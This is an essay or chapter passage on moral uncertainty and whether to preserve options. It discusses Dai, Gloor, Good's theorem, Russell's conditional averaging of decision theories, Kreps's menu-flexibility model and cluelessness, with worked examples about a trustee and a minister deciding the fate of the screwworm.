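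Gloor replied that a much more intelligent version of himself might see more considerations and be just as disoriented. He also saw a downside to waiting. Knowing that he wanted to reduce suffering motivated him, and he doubted that he would have had nearly as many important ideas if he had stayed uncertain about his values. On consciousness, though, he agreed with Dai that they should defer. He thinks early convictions are more reasonable on questions such as how much of one's life to devote to helping others, because people have to settle these in practice and future discoveries seem unlikely to make them much easier.

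The two positions differ less than they seem to, because someone can hold a conviction without acting on it irreversibly. Gloor describes a conviction as little more than high confidence that one won't change one's mind. A minister could be convinced that species have no value in themselves, order the extermination of the screwworm, and still keep the laboratory colony. Dai's argument implies that she should keep the colony. It gives her much less reason to suppress her conviction, unless it would make her careless about the colony.

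### Acting as if there were an answer

Someone who thinks one of Dai's last two alternatives is probably true might still decide to wait. Waiting could lead to something of great value if there is an answer, and she may think little is lost by waiting if there is none, because then nothing matters much anyway. This wager on moral realism would make Dai's argument work even for people who doubt that there is anything to find.

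Gloor treats two versions of realism separately because realists disagree about what moral facts are. On a more detailed question in the PhilPapers survey, 32% of those who answered favoured naturalist realism, which holds that moral facts are ordinary facts. Another 27% favoured non-naturalism, which holds that they are a special kind of fact that nobody could state in other terms.

For the naturalist version, Gloor compares moral views to mountains. If naturalist realism is true, there is a single mountain, and careful thinkers will all recognise it once the fog clears. If it is false, there are several, and different people can reasonably climb different ones. Gloor says that a person who sees several mountains and feels no pull towards any of them should take the wager, because she has nothing to lose from more reflection. (She does lose whatever she could have achieved in the meantime,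 which she may regret once she has picked a mountain.) A person who has already found her mountain would have to give it up, at least for a while, to take the wager. Gloor thinks that loss is just as bad as missing the moral truth would be, because she is drawn to her mountain for the same reason whether or not there are others. She wants to help people, and helping is no less important to her because others might do it differently.

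The trustee's example shows how much depends on this. Suppose she is committed to A. If there is a truth to discover, acting now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 72, as before. If there isn't, nothing can show that A is mistaken, so acting on it now achieves the full 100 by the only standard she has. Waiting achieves 90, because the delay still costs her a tenth of the endowment. If p is her credence that there is a truth to discover, she should wait when:

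72p + 90(1 − p) > 60p + 100(1 − p)

This holds when p is more than about 45%. If she thinks that success matters only a tenth as much when there is no moral truth, the threshold falls to about 8%. If she thinks it doesn't matter at all, any credence above zero is enough. The wager therefore depends mostly on the claim that little is at stake without moral facts, which Gloor rejects.

He seems to be right about people who mainly want to help others. A marathon runner doesn't lose interest in training when she learns that a sprinter is fit in a different way. He may be wrong about people who mainly want to do whatever is truly right, since by their own account they would lose their purpose if nothing were truly right. But "little is at stake without moral facts" is itself a claim about what matters. If there are no normative facts, no fact makes that claim true, and a person who still cares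 about her projects isn't overlooking anything.

The wager on non-naturalism appeals to people of this second type. Gloor thinks it begs the question and has unwise implications. It is also weak as an argument for waiting, because irreducible moral facts, as Gloor describes them, do not interact with the physical world, and it is hard to see how research could detect them. Non-naturalists often reply that mathematicians learn about numbers without physical contact with them. If that comparison fails, a trustee could be certain that non-natural moral facts exist and still have no reason to wait for anyone to discover them.

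### How fast philosophy moves

A truth that would take ten thousand years to find is no reason to wait, even if everyone shares it and could in principle discover it. The trustee should give up a tenth of her endowment only if she has at least a one-in-six chance of learning whether A or B is true. If the chance were 1%, she should give up at most about 0.7%.

Most philosophers think their subject makes progress. In the PhilPapers survey, 42% say there has been a lot, 47% say a little, and 4% say none. More than half say there is a lot of philosophical knowledge. But they are judging their own profession, and those who responded may have been slightly more optimistic than those who didn't. When Bourget and Chalmers adjusted the figures for gender and area of specialisation, the share who see a lot of progress fell by about three percentage points.

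The comparison with 2009 is less encouraging, because over eleven years none of the three ethical theories gained or lost more than two percentage points relative to the others, and the split on Newcomb's problem barely changed. Among people who answered both surveys, most shifts across all subjects were below two points, which fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. Opinion moved further on some other subjects, such as logic, but much of the change seems to have come from younger philosophers joining departments, and it may reflect progress or fashion. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

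Eleven years is a short time, though, in a subject more than two thousand years old. Counting supporters also misses some kinds of progress. Philosophers might find new objections, abandon the crudest versions of each theory, or discover that a question was confused, without changing which theory they support. A trustee could benefit from any of these without learning which theory is true.

Optimists can also point to moral change outside universities, which Gloor cites as a reason to expect more moral discoveries. But he also notes that by the late eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham was already calling for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women, and had written in favour of decriminalising homosexuality and protecting animals. Our moral views are far ahead of those of the average person of his time, but it is less obvious that they are far ahead of Bentham's.

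If Bentham is typical, moral progress since his time has consisted largely of persuading everyone else. That would favour Ngo over Dai in their dispute about political activism and careful reasoning. But Bentham was one man, and his contemporaries could not easily tell which radical thinkers later generations would admire.

Dai is pessimistic about philosophical argument as people now conduct it. In the *Reminder* discussion, he declined to dispute Gloor's particular views because he saw little chance of changing anyone's mind, citing the interminable philosophical debates of the past. He is optimistic about the future because he thinks humans have explored only a tiny fraction of the possible arguments, and that philosophy might become much clearer to more intelligent minds, perhaps including our own after enhancement. *Reminder* suggests that solving morality may require science to reach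 a stage where nothing fundamental remains to be discovered. Neither idea includes a timeline, and past progress is a poor guide to what very different minds could do.

Slow progress matters least when much depends on an option, as in MacAskill's example of human extinction, or when the option is cheap to keep. A laboratory colony of screwworms is so cheap that it is probably worth keeping even for a small chance that someone will want it. The minister would need much faster progress to justify leaving the flies in the wild until philosophers agree.

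## Does the argument need a theory of rationality it says we lack?

Each calculation that favoured waiting relied on the assumption that people should maximise expected value, and Dai thinks nobody yet knows whether they should. A critic can therefore object that, by his own view, Dai can't justify his advice about how to choose under uncertainty.

His advice would contradict his doubts only if he held that we know nothing about rational choice. Someone unsure which theory of rationality is right can still rely on a principle that the competing theories share. But the argument does need some premise about choice, roughly that it is better to decide after learning more, and that premise might be false. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, points out a circularity. Gathering information is itself a gamble, so we need to know which risks are worth taking before we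 can say what is worth learning, but which risks are worth taking is one of the things we might want to learn.

### Good's theorem

The obvious support for the premise is Good's theorem of 1967, that free information never lowers expected utility (utility being a measure of how much the agent values an outcome). The proof takes a few lines. An agent must choose one act from a fixed list. Before choosing, she could make an observation with possible results e₁, e₂ and so on. Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given result e. If she doesn't look, she has to choose one act for all cases, and the best she can do is:

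max over a of [ P(e₁) × EU(a | e₁) + P(e₂) × EU(a | e₂) + … ]

If she looks, she can choose the best act for each result:

P(e₁) × [max over a of EU(a | e₁)] + P(e₂) × [max over a of EU(a | e₂)] + …

Let a\* be the act she would choose without looking. Whatever she observes, a\* is still on the list, so the best act given that result is at least as good as a\*. This holds for every result, so it also holds on average, and the second total can't be smaller than the first. It is larger if some possible result would lead her to an act better than a\*.

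The proof makes several assumptions:

- The information is free, and every act is still available after she looks.
- Neither looking nor the choice she goes on to make affects how likely the various states of the world are. Decision theorists call this act-state independence.
- She has a precise probability for every possibility, knows exactly what she has learned, and revises her probabilities in the standard way.
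- She maximises expected utility, and is certain that she will still do so after looking.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) gives free information and act-state independence as the standard conditions for such theorems. Russell points out that the theorems also require certainty about one's future rule of choice, which someone unsure about decision theory lacks.

### When learning makes things worse

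Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory allows a rational person to dislike risk more than expected utility theory permits. To score a gamble, she starts with the worst utility it could bring, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by some function of its probability rather than by the probability itself. Russell's examples use the square of the probability, which shrinks the weight of unlikely gains.

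One of these examples shows why such a person might avoid free information. A gamble depends on two fair coin tosses. If the first lands tails, she gets 32. If both land heads, she gets 96. If the first lands heads and the second lands tails, she gets nothing. Her alternative is a certain 23. The gamble's ordinary expected utility is 40. But she has a three-in-four chance of getting at least 32 and a one-in-four chance of getting 64 more than that, so its risk-weighted utility is (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22. She therefore prefers the certain 23.

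Suppose someone offers to tell her how the first coin landed before she decides. If it was heads, the gamble is worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24, and if it was tails, the gamble guarantees her 32. She can see in advance that she will gamble either way, so accepting the information amounts to accepting the gamble, which she values at 22 before hearing the result. She should therefore refuse to hear about the coin, and even give up as much as one unit to avoid hearing. Russell notes that Buchak herself finds this sort of avoidance "somewhat unpalatable".

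People without precise probabilities can run into similar trouble. Suppose a minister can say only that the probability that species have value in themselves is somewhere between 10% and 90%. She can bet on a fair coin, winning 150 on heads and losing 100 on tails, for an expected gain of 25. Before she bets, an oracle offers to tell her for free whether "the coin landed heads" and "species have value in themselves" are both true or both false, or only one is true. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that species have value in themselves, which is anywhere from 10% to 90%. If they don't match, it becomes the probability that species lack such value, which has the same range. If she judges bets by their worst expected result, then whichever answer she hears, she now scores the bet at −75 and turns down a good bet she would have taken without the information. A more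 permissive rule would let her take the bet anyway, but choosing between such rules is part of the problem.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the news of having done it would be. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking only the closed box, which is worth $990,000 on average if the predictor is 99% accurate. Suppose the agent could look inside that box first, and the predictor can also foresee what she will do after looking. Once she knows the contents, she will take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so looking reduces her expected winnings to $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends that she pay a large sum, if necessary, to avoid looking. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, recommends taking both boxes whether or not she looks, so looking does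 not reduce her expected winnings.

Dai's own theory comes into play in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it has predicted that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The policy of refusing is worth nothing. But if she reconsiders after learning that the coin landed tails, she will refuse, because the $10,000 is out of reach and paying would just cost her $100. The predictor knows she would reconsider, so she would have received nothing on heads either. Her willingness to respond to new information has cost her an expected $4,950.

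Under updateless decision theory, she should follow the policy that looked best before the toss, which means paying. She can still use information, because a policy can include instructions such as "if the forest contains a rare gene, preserve it". Dai isn't inconsistent either, since someone could adopt in advance the policy "keep the resources, investigate, and do what turns out to be best".

But the example does create a tension in the idea of keeping options open. Preserving an option usually means staying free to reconsider, and here that freedom has a serious drawback. The ability to bind oneself is also an option, and it can expire. Someone who hasn't committed herself before she hears "tails" has missed her chance, unless she already accepts a theory that tells her to act as if she had. If Dai's theory is right, people may sometimes have to commit themselves before they learn more,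 including whether his theory is right, in order to protect their ability to do the best thing.

### A free oracle

Someone who doesn't know which theory of choice is correct would presumably like to find out. Russell tests this idea with a character called Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or stake it on a fair coin toss to win a mug worth 96. She gives 50% credence to expected utility theory, which favours the gamble, and 50% to risk-weighted theory, which favours keeping the sticker. An oracle offers to tell her for free which theory is correct, and she will then follow that theory.

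| Act | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Plain average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Both theories rank asking the oracle below gambling without asking. On expected utility theory, asking adds a 50% chance of ending up with the inferior sticker. On risk-weighted theory, asking is an even worse gamble than the original one. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because Rita may not be maximising expected utility after she hears the answer. Averaging the two theories' scores doesn't favour asking either.

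The problem affects any rule that ranks one act above another whenever all the theories under consideration do. According to Russell, that includes maximising expected choiceworthiness, following the theory one finds most likely, choosing the act most likely to be right, and the voting rules philosophers have proposed for moral uncertainty. Under each of these rules, Rita should turn down a free answer to the question troubling her.

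Russell's remedy is to count a theory's scores only in cases where that theory is true. If expected utility theory is correct, asking the oracle leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48 on that theory. If risk-weighted theory is correct, asking leads her to keep the sticker, which is worth 32 on that theory. The average is 40, so she should ask. The earlier calculations about the trustee used this conditional method. With 60% credence in A, the trustee would score a free, infallible oracle at 100 by the conditional method but only 52 by the plain one, less than the 60 she expects from following A at once.

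Russell proves that normative information is always worth having, in the sense at issue, only under rules that combine the theories' conditional verdicts, and that such rules must give every theory with some chance of being true at least the power to break ties. If partial answers are also always worth having, the rule must add up weighted scores from the different theories. The weights need not match anyone's credences, and nobody has to know an exchange rate between the theories beforehand. Dai could therefore defend the value of moral inquiry without first solving the problem of comparing theories, but he would still need a way to set the weights.

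The conflict with empirical information arises when Russell gives a second character, Rico, a version of the two-coin gamble. If risk-weighted theory is correct, the coins determine Rico's payoff as before. If expected utility theory is correct, he gets 23 however the coins land. He can also decline the gamble and take a certain 23. The two options are then equally good under expected utility theory, so risk-weighted theory breaks the tie. Under that theory, Rico should decline if he knows nothing about the coins, but gamble once he knows how the first one landed, whether heads or tails. He should therefore refuse to learn how it landed. Rico will sometimes avoid information if he defers even slightly to a theory under which doing so is sometimes right.

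Russell considers giving up the claim that normative information is always valuable, the matching claim about empirical information, or both, and doesn't know which option is right. Dai needs only the weaker claim that learning is usually worthwhile, which allows exceptions. Rico loses little by hearing about the coin, a tenth of a unit if he gives risk-weighted theory 10% credence and uses the conditional average. The conflict between the two claims also depends on uncertainty about attitudes to risk. Russell notes that someone unsure only about which outcomes are valuable can consistently want both kinds of information. For example, a minister who accepts expected utility theory can want to know both what the screwworm does to deer numbers and whether its species matters in itself.

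Dietrich and Jabarian distinguish several versions of the averaging rule, and one of them avoids the conflict. It scores each final outcome on each theory, then averages over the outcomes and theories together. The theories' attitudes to risk don't enter the calculation, so they can't make anyone avoid information. But this version leaves out what risk-averse theories imply about risk, and Dai says we don't know whether those theories are right about it.

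Learning about rationality can also be useless or unwelcome. Harris imagines discovering that a very pessimistic theory of choice is correct. Every available act might then look worse than before, while the best act stayed the same. Harris identifies a condition under which accepting free information is rational according to every decision theory, but not all information satisfies it. This bears on whether societies should pay people to study decision-making, a question that Harris thinks has received surprisingly little attention.

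### Becoming clearer about one's values

London and Mohseni look at a different kind of learning, in which people come to understand more precisely what they already value. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first, each thinks sharing it would be no better than fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realises she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises he wants the rind for his pastries. If they divide the orange accordingly, both do better than they had expected.

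Reflection has positive expected value here for much the same reason that information does in Good's theorem. Suppose the baker values sharing at 10 because he hasn't distinguished two ways of doing it, which he would value at 14 and 6. (The figures are invented and assume he thinks the two equally likely.) Once he sees the difference, he can aim for the better one. London and Mohseni prove that pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility under quite general conditions. They also find that when both players in a two-person zero-sum game refine their values, they will almost certainly discover a way for both to gain. This is notable because ordinary information can be harmful in games, where one player's choice may affect or reveal what the other will do.

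London and Mohseni's theorem supports reflection by people who think they have roughly the right values and need to specify them better. It is less helpful for someone who might discover that her values were wrong. They assume that agents don't expect refinement to shift their preferences in any particular direction, and say that the benefits come from making existing commitments more precise. The theorem also uses an expected-utility framework, although they say it extends to agents who cannot put all their values on one scale. It cannot show people who doubt the whole framework that they ought to reflect.

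### Deciding how to decide

If Rita adopts Russell's conditional average, she could doubt that too. She would then seem to need a rule for choosing between rules, and another in case she doubted that one. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney sets out the problem by supposing that a rule applies only to people who are confident enough that it is correct. An agent unsure between conflicting rules at one level must then appeal to a rule at the next level up. If she is unsure at every level, she never reaches a rule that permits her to do anything, so she cannot choose rationally.

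Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it. He proposes the enkratic principle, which requires people to act in line with their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. Even someone who rejected this principle would be irrational to violate it, though her doubts about ordinary moral rules could still affect what she ought to do.

If Tarsney is right, Dai cannot be sceptical about every principle of rationality. The principle that Dai must accept is modest, though, and doesn't by itself favour keeping options open. Under it, a minister should keep the laboratory colony of screwworms only if, given her other beliefs, she has more reason to keep it than to destroy it. People would then conclude that they should preserve options from what they already believe, and those who started with very different beliefs might not.

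Harris has another solution, called "when forced, do your best". At any moment, a person should keep deliberating if that seems worthwhile given what she currently thinks, and otherwise she should act. She rarely has to go up more than a few levels, because deliberating forever is normally a bad option. Someone who sees a five-cent coin in the gutter should quickly decide whether to pick it up and save her energy for something more important. Harris prefers this to a proposal that assigns each act a range of values at every level and looks for a value on which all the ranges agree, because real people can't carry that out and it needs strong assumptions to guarantee a unique answer.

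The choice between acting and deliberating is a smaller version of the trustee's choice. Dai can use Harris's rule to recommend waiting without a finished theory of rationality, because people following the rule rely on whatever views they have now. But those views may be badly mistaken. People with a poor sense of what is worth thinking about will stop deliberating too early or continue too long, and the rule gives them no way to notice.

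Russell reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Under rules that add up scores from different theories, the correct way of combining them determines what a person ought to do, even if she doesn't know what it is, so no second method is needed to combine the methods. These rules also imply that she should learn which method is correct when she has the opportunity, but she may not be able to work out what she should do in the meantime.

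### Whether moral doubt matters at all

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject the idea that people should adjust their actions to their moral uncertainty. They agree that uncertainty about ordinary facts can matter. Hedden's example in *Does MITE Make Right?* is a friend with a headache and some pills that may be painkillers or rat poison. But they don't think moral uncertainty works the same way. On Tarsney's description of the view, if eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for a person than the alternatives, she ought to eat it, even if she has compelling arguments that it is a serious wrong.

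This would undercut Dai's argument at the start. If species have no value in themselves, a minister's 30% credence that they do would give her no reason to spend anything on a colony. If they do have value, she ought to protect them for that reason, and her uncertainty would again be irrelevant.

Podgorski summarises two of the arguments for this view in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*. Weatherson thinks people should care about happiness, suffering and whatever else makes acts right or wrong. Someone who adjusts her behaviour to the probability that an act is wrong cares instead about rightness itself, which he regards as a kind of fetish. Harman argues that ignorance of the facts can excuse a person from blame, but ignorance of morality can't. It doesn't obviously follow from this claim about blame that an uncertain person has no use for advice. Weatherson's argument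 seems weak in the minister's case, since she may want to know whether species matter because she cares about whatever is at stake in losing one.

Hedden argues that maximising expected choiceworthiness does not work. In one of his examples, a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, so total happiness would double. Someone is unsure whether total or average happiness matters. If she represents each theory's value in the simplest way, then to maximise expected choiceworthiness she should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average matters. She could correct for this by multiplying the average by some large number, but any number would seem arbitrary. Hedden tentatively concludes that there is no interesting sense of "ought" that depends on uncertainty about fundamental moral facts.

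Podgorski answers with a case in which ignoring moral uncertainty leads to an absurd result. An honest angel who knows what is good gives Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She can tell from the squeal inside that the box holds one of two creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She gives equal credence to two theories of value. On theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On theory B, the values are reversed. Theory A is true.

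Heloise obviously ought to open the box. But suppose she evaluates it by the true theory alone, using her ordinary uncertainty about which creature is inside. She gives each creature a 50% chance, so the expected value of opening the box is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and on this calculation she should leave it shut. The calculation goes wrong because her beliefs about the box depend on her beliefs about value. If A is true, the angel has brought an azzip, and if B is true, a buzzip. The plain average of the two theories also comes to −0.5, but Russell's conditional method gives the correct answer of +1. Podgorski thinks that people who take moral uncertainty into account can easily adopt this kind of repair, and that people who ignore moral uncertainty have no similar repair.

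Heloise's case is peculiar, and it doesn't answer every argument on the other side. But some of Dai's conclusion would hold even if moral uncertainty were irrelevant, because how people will behave is an ordinary fact. If species do have value in themselves and many ministers are going to decide they don't, a law requiring all ministers to keep a laboratory colony would do some good by the standard of the true theory. Hedden's view allows that kind of reason to preserve options, but it doesn't allow reasons based on the minister's own moral doubts, which Dai's argument mainly relies on.

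### How far the theories agree

Dai's best reply to the charge of circularity is that many rival theories of rational choice recommend keeping options open, so he doesn't need to know which of them is right. For this reply to work, he has to be careful about what counts as agreement. Both of Rita's theories recommend that she refuse the oracle, so if unanimity were enough, it would sometimes count against moral inquiry.

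The reply is more convincing in Russell's conditional form. If a given theory is true, then by its own standard it is better for people to discover it while they still have the resources to follow it than to commit themselves to a rival now. This is compatible with nearly every theory on which some acts are better than others, including theories that conflict on everything else. The reply still assumes that a theory's verdicts about cases where it is false don't count, but this is much weaker than assuming a complete theory of rationality.

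When waiting sacrifices little, the main theories of choice also mostly agree in practice. If nobody is predicting the agent's choice and she keeps all her present options, causal and evidential expected utility theory and updateless decision theory all favour learning. Risk-weighted theory has exceptions like the two-coin gamble, but it can also make learning more attractive. In the trustee's basic example, she should accept a loss of up to 25% while she waits. If she replaced the probabilities of success with their squares, the limit would rise to about 44%. If she liked risk and used their square roots, it would fall to about 13%. All three attitudes recommend giving up a tenth of the endowment, but they disagree about giving up a third. The agreement can therefore support small sacrifices to preserve options, but it doesn't show that preservation should come before everything else.

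Some people would object to waiting even when they would lose little by it. Someone who follows the theory she finds most likely may see a later change of mind as a loss by that theory's standards. A minister who thinks species are worthless in themselves might worry that her successors will use the laboratory colony to bring back a fly that tortures animals. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues against following the most likely theory because doing so can require a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the agent takes seriously. MacAskill and Ord, in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, also reject this approach, because they think people should consider how much is at stake on each theory as well as how likely it is. But Gustafsson's objection also applies to two of the methods recommended in *Moral Uncertainty*,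 the Borda rule and matching the theories' variance.

The theories also disagree when other people respond to whether someone can reconsider. A government may be able to borrow at a lower interest rate if its successors cannot easily repeal the law that obliges them to repay. Keeping repeal easy would cost it money before anyone had learned anything. Counterfactual mugging is an extreme version of the same problem, in which theories that evaluate policies disagree with theories that evaluate acts one at a time.

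Russell's analysis also leaves out some theories that someone might take seriously, including those that give some outcomes infinite value and those on which two acts may be impossible to rank. If some theory held that acting today was infinitely important, a tiny credence in it could outweigh everything gained by waiting. There may also be theories that nobody has thought of. Harris wrote in 2021 that the first serious rival to expected utility as an account of how people should choose had appeared only within the previous decade. The theories that philosophers can now compare may be a small and unrepresentative sample. If so, agreement among those theories is only modest evidence of what the correct theory would recommend.

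## Can anyone tell which acts keep the right options open?

Even if every theory of rational choice recommended keeping options open, a minister who wanted to follow this advice would still have to compare the options each of her acts leaves open and predict what would come of leaving them open. Economists have worked on the comparison since the 1970s, but some philosophers think nobody can make the prediction.

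### The value of a longer menu

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Someone booking a restaurant for next week makes this kind of choice. If she were sure she would want fish, a restaurant that serves fish and steak would be no better for her than one that serves only fish. Kreps allows her to prefer the longer menu to either dish alone, and assumes that adding dishes never makes a menu worse for her. He also has to assume that if adding a dish to a menu doesn't make it better for her, adding that dish to a longer version of the menu doesn't either.

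Kreps proved that such a person chooses as if she had a list of tastes she might turn out to have. Sadowski writes the value of a menu A as:

V(A) = Σ μ(s) × [max over x in A of uₛ(x)]

Here s is one of her possible future tastes, μ(s) is its weight, and uₛ(x) is how much she would like dish x if she had that taste. For each taste, she takes the value of the best dish on the menu, multiplies it by the taste's weight, and adds up the results. Fisher's E[max(P, D)] has the same form, with "preserve" and "develop" as the options.

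We can apply the formula to Dai's problem by replacing tastes with moral theories. In the minister's first example, exterminating the screwworm scored +10 if species have no value in themselves (70% credence) and −20 if they do (30%). Leaving it alone scored 0. If she will learn which view is true before she acts, a law that permits either course is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A law that orders extermination is worth 1, and a law that forbids it is worth 0.

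She could do this sum because she already had a list of theories, with credences and scores. Kreps instead starts with a person's ranking of menus and infers the tastes that would explain it. But the ranking does not determine how likely the person thinks each taste is, because doubling every score under one taste and halving its weight leaves the value of every menu unchanged. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* removes some of this ambiguity by giving the person a richer set of options. It also allows her to sometimes prefer a shorter menu, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant with no desserts.

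The model does have one attraction for Dai, who suspects that the right theory may be one nobody has thought of. Nehring (1999) notes that people may want flexibility because they expect contingencies they cannot foresee. Someone can therefore sensibly prefer a longer menu without being able to list her reasons for wanting each dish. But the model does not determine how much she should give up to get it.

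### Counting options

A measure that didn't depend on anyone's values would suit Dai better, since he thinks we don't know which values are right. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer, using three conditions:

1. Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom. Van Hees, in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, gives this condition its usual name, indifference between no-choice situations.
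2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. If we add the same new option to two sets, their ranking stays the same.

Together, these conditions imply that only the number of options matters, though each looks harmless. Take four different options, a, b, c and d. By the first condition, {a} and {c} offer equal freedom. Adding b to both shows that {a, b} offers as much freedom as {c, b}. Similarly, {b} and {d} offer equal freedom, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} offers as much as {d, c}. So {a, b} offers as much freedom as {c, d}, and the same holds for any two pairs. Similar steps work for larger sets. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive" principle.

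Suppose one law requires the minister to exterminate the screwworm but lets her release the gene drive in Texas, Panama or Brazil. A second law lets her choose whether to exterminate it. If we measure freedom by counting options, the first law offers more, because it gives her three options instead of two. But the choice of release site doesn't help her if species turn out to matter. By Kreps's formula, the first law is worth 1 and the second is worth 7.

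The third condition causes the problem. An order to leave the fly alone offers no choice, and neither does an order to exterminate it using flights from Texas. If we add the option of exterminating it using flights from Panama to each order, the first now offers a real choice about whether to exterminate the fly, while the second only offers a choice of where the flights start. The condition still requires us to treat the two as offering equal choice.

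Any rule for treating similar options as one, or for leaving some options out, relies on some view of what matters. The three release sites are similar only to someone who doesn't care where the flies are released. If the people living near the Brazilian site had refused permission, a minister who cared about consent would see an important difference. Counting only the options that a reasonable person could want requires knowing which wants are reasonable. And a minister who was certain that species are worthless would be right, given her beliefs, to see no reason to prefer one law to the other.

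We can compare two sets of options without relying on values only when one set contains the other. In that case, Kreps's formula never ranks the larger set lower, whatever the weights. The laboratory colony comes close to this case, because a government that keeps it can still destroy it next year but can't get it back after destroying it. The sets don't fully nest, though, because upkeep costs money that could have paid for something else, and the flies might escape.

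### What counts as a resource?

Dai's definition requires the ability to do the best thing "with the most resources", but resources, like options, are hard to add up because their value depends on what someone wants. For example, a tonne of uranium is useful to someone who wants electricity but a nuisance to someone who wants an unspoiled hillside.

Dai had raised this difficulty himself in an earlier discussion of AI systems that would learn people's intermediate goals, such as getting resources, without first working out their ultimate ones. He said such a system might learn a list of useful materials and how much people value a gram of each in familiar circumstances, which would be fairly easy but of little help in new ones. Or it might learn the general concept of a resource and apply it in an unfamiliar setting, but he doubted that anything could weigh one resource against another there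 without at least a rough idea of what they were ultimately for.

The researcher he was talking to answered that a rough idea might be enough. A system could be confident that people don't want to die and probably prefer happiness to suffering, without a complete account of their values. Dai could give the same answer in defending normative option value, but the principle would then rest on some assumptions about value.

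The assumptions matter most when each of two acts rules out options that the other would keep. Suppose settlers want to build a city in a wild valley. If the government refuses, they will take their money and skills abroad. If it agrees, they will clear an ancient forest that nobody can restore, but the city will produce wealth, scholars and a larger population, which later generations could use for many purposes. The word "preserve" in Dai's principle favours keeping the forest, while "accumulate" favours building the city.

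To say which act preserves more option value, the government needs credences in the theories and an exchange rate between them, as some invented figures show. If wild nature has great value in itself, leaving the valley is worth 100 and settling it is worth nothing. If the number of people living good lives is what counts, settling it now is worth 100 and leaving it is worth 20, because a later city would start without these settlers. With credence p in the first view, leaving has an expected value of 100p + 20(1 − p) and settling has an expected value of 100(1 − p), so the government should leave the valley if p is more than about 44%. Doubling both values on the second view raises that threshold to about 62%.

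The usual reply is that energy, knowledge and security serve almost any aim. This is a good reply when one act provides more of everything. A society with ten units of energy and five of knowledge is better placed for nearly any purpose than one with eight and four. But whether it is better placed than a society with twenty units of energy and two of knowledge depends on what people will want to do.

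How people acquire these things also matters. If wild nature has value in itself, a society that dams every river for electric power destroys some of the value it wanted the power to promote. A country can make itself more secure in ways that endanger its neighbour, and a state that was safe from every rival might also be able to resist reform. Some knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, is dangerous.

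Extra resources also matter more on some theories than on others. On a theory that adds up happiness, a second galaxy may be worth as much as the first, while a modest planet is nearly enough on a theory that mainly requires people to keep promises and not to kill. Someone who pursues "the most resources" is therefore preparing mainly for the theories on which extra resources matter most. She can justify this on the grounds that being unprepared would lose the most value on those theories, but that already requires comparing the stakes across theories.

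### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even with an agreed measure, the minister would have to predict what her acts will do. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness in 2016. If the minister helps a stranger across the road, she slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom, which children are conceived, and eventually who lives in the next century. One of those children might become a tyrant, but so might a child conceived because she had walked on, and she has no more reason to expect the one than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks the minister can reasonably let such possibilities cancel out.

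Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons for and against an act and no clear way to weigh them. Giving away bed nets saves children from malaria, but it also affects population size, economic growth and politics. Each of these effects might do good or harm over the centuries. People can give reasons for expecting either, and nothing guarantees that those reasons balance.

Acts meant to preserve options can involve complex cluelessness too. For example, to protect humanity's future, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, spent years pursuing a plan to build the first human-level AI and make it safe. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai believes the plan instead helped inspire today's AI companies and the race between them, partly through the founding of DeepMind. He says he warned Yudkowsky at the time that it would probably backfire. Ngo and Dai both find it plausible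 that LessWrong's influence on AI risk has been harmful overall, but Dai thinks more careful thinkers could have foreseen and prevented much of the harm. His warning is some evidence for this, although people remember warnings that came true more easily than those that didn't.

### Unawareness

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues for the more radical conclusion that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, should suspend judgment. He thinks that many of the outcomes that matter to them haven't occurred to anyone, and that others have occurred to us only in vague terms, a condition he calls unawareness. For example, "humans settle other galaxies" covers futures that range from wonderful to terrible.

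DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that a version of ourselves who reasoned perfectly would assign the first act a higher expected value. Second, we have no such reason if our picture of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our picture of any act's total consequences is too coarse. It follows that impartial concern for everyone gives nobody a reason to prefer any act to any other. People can still act on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

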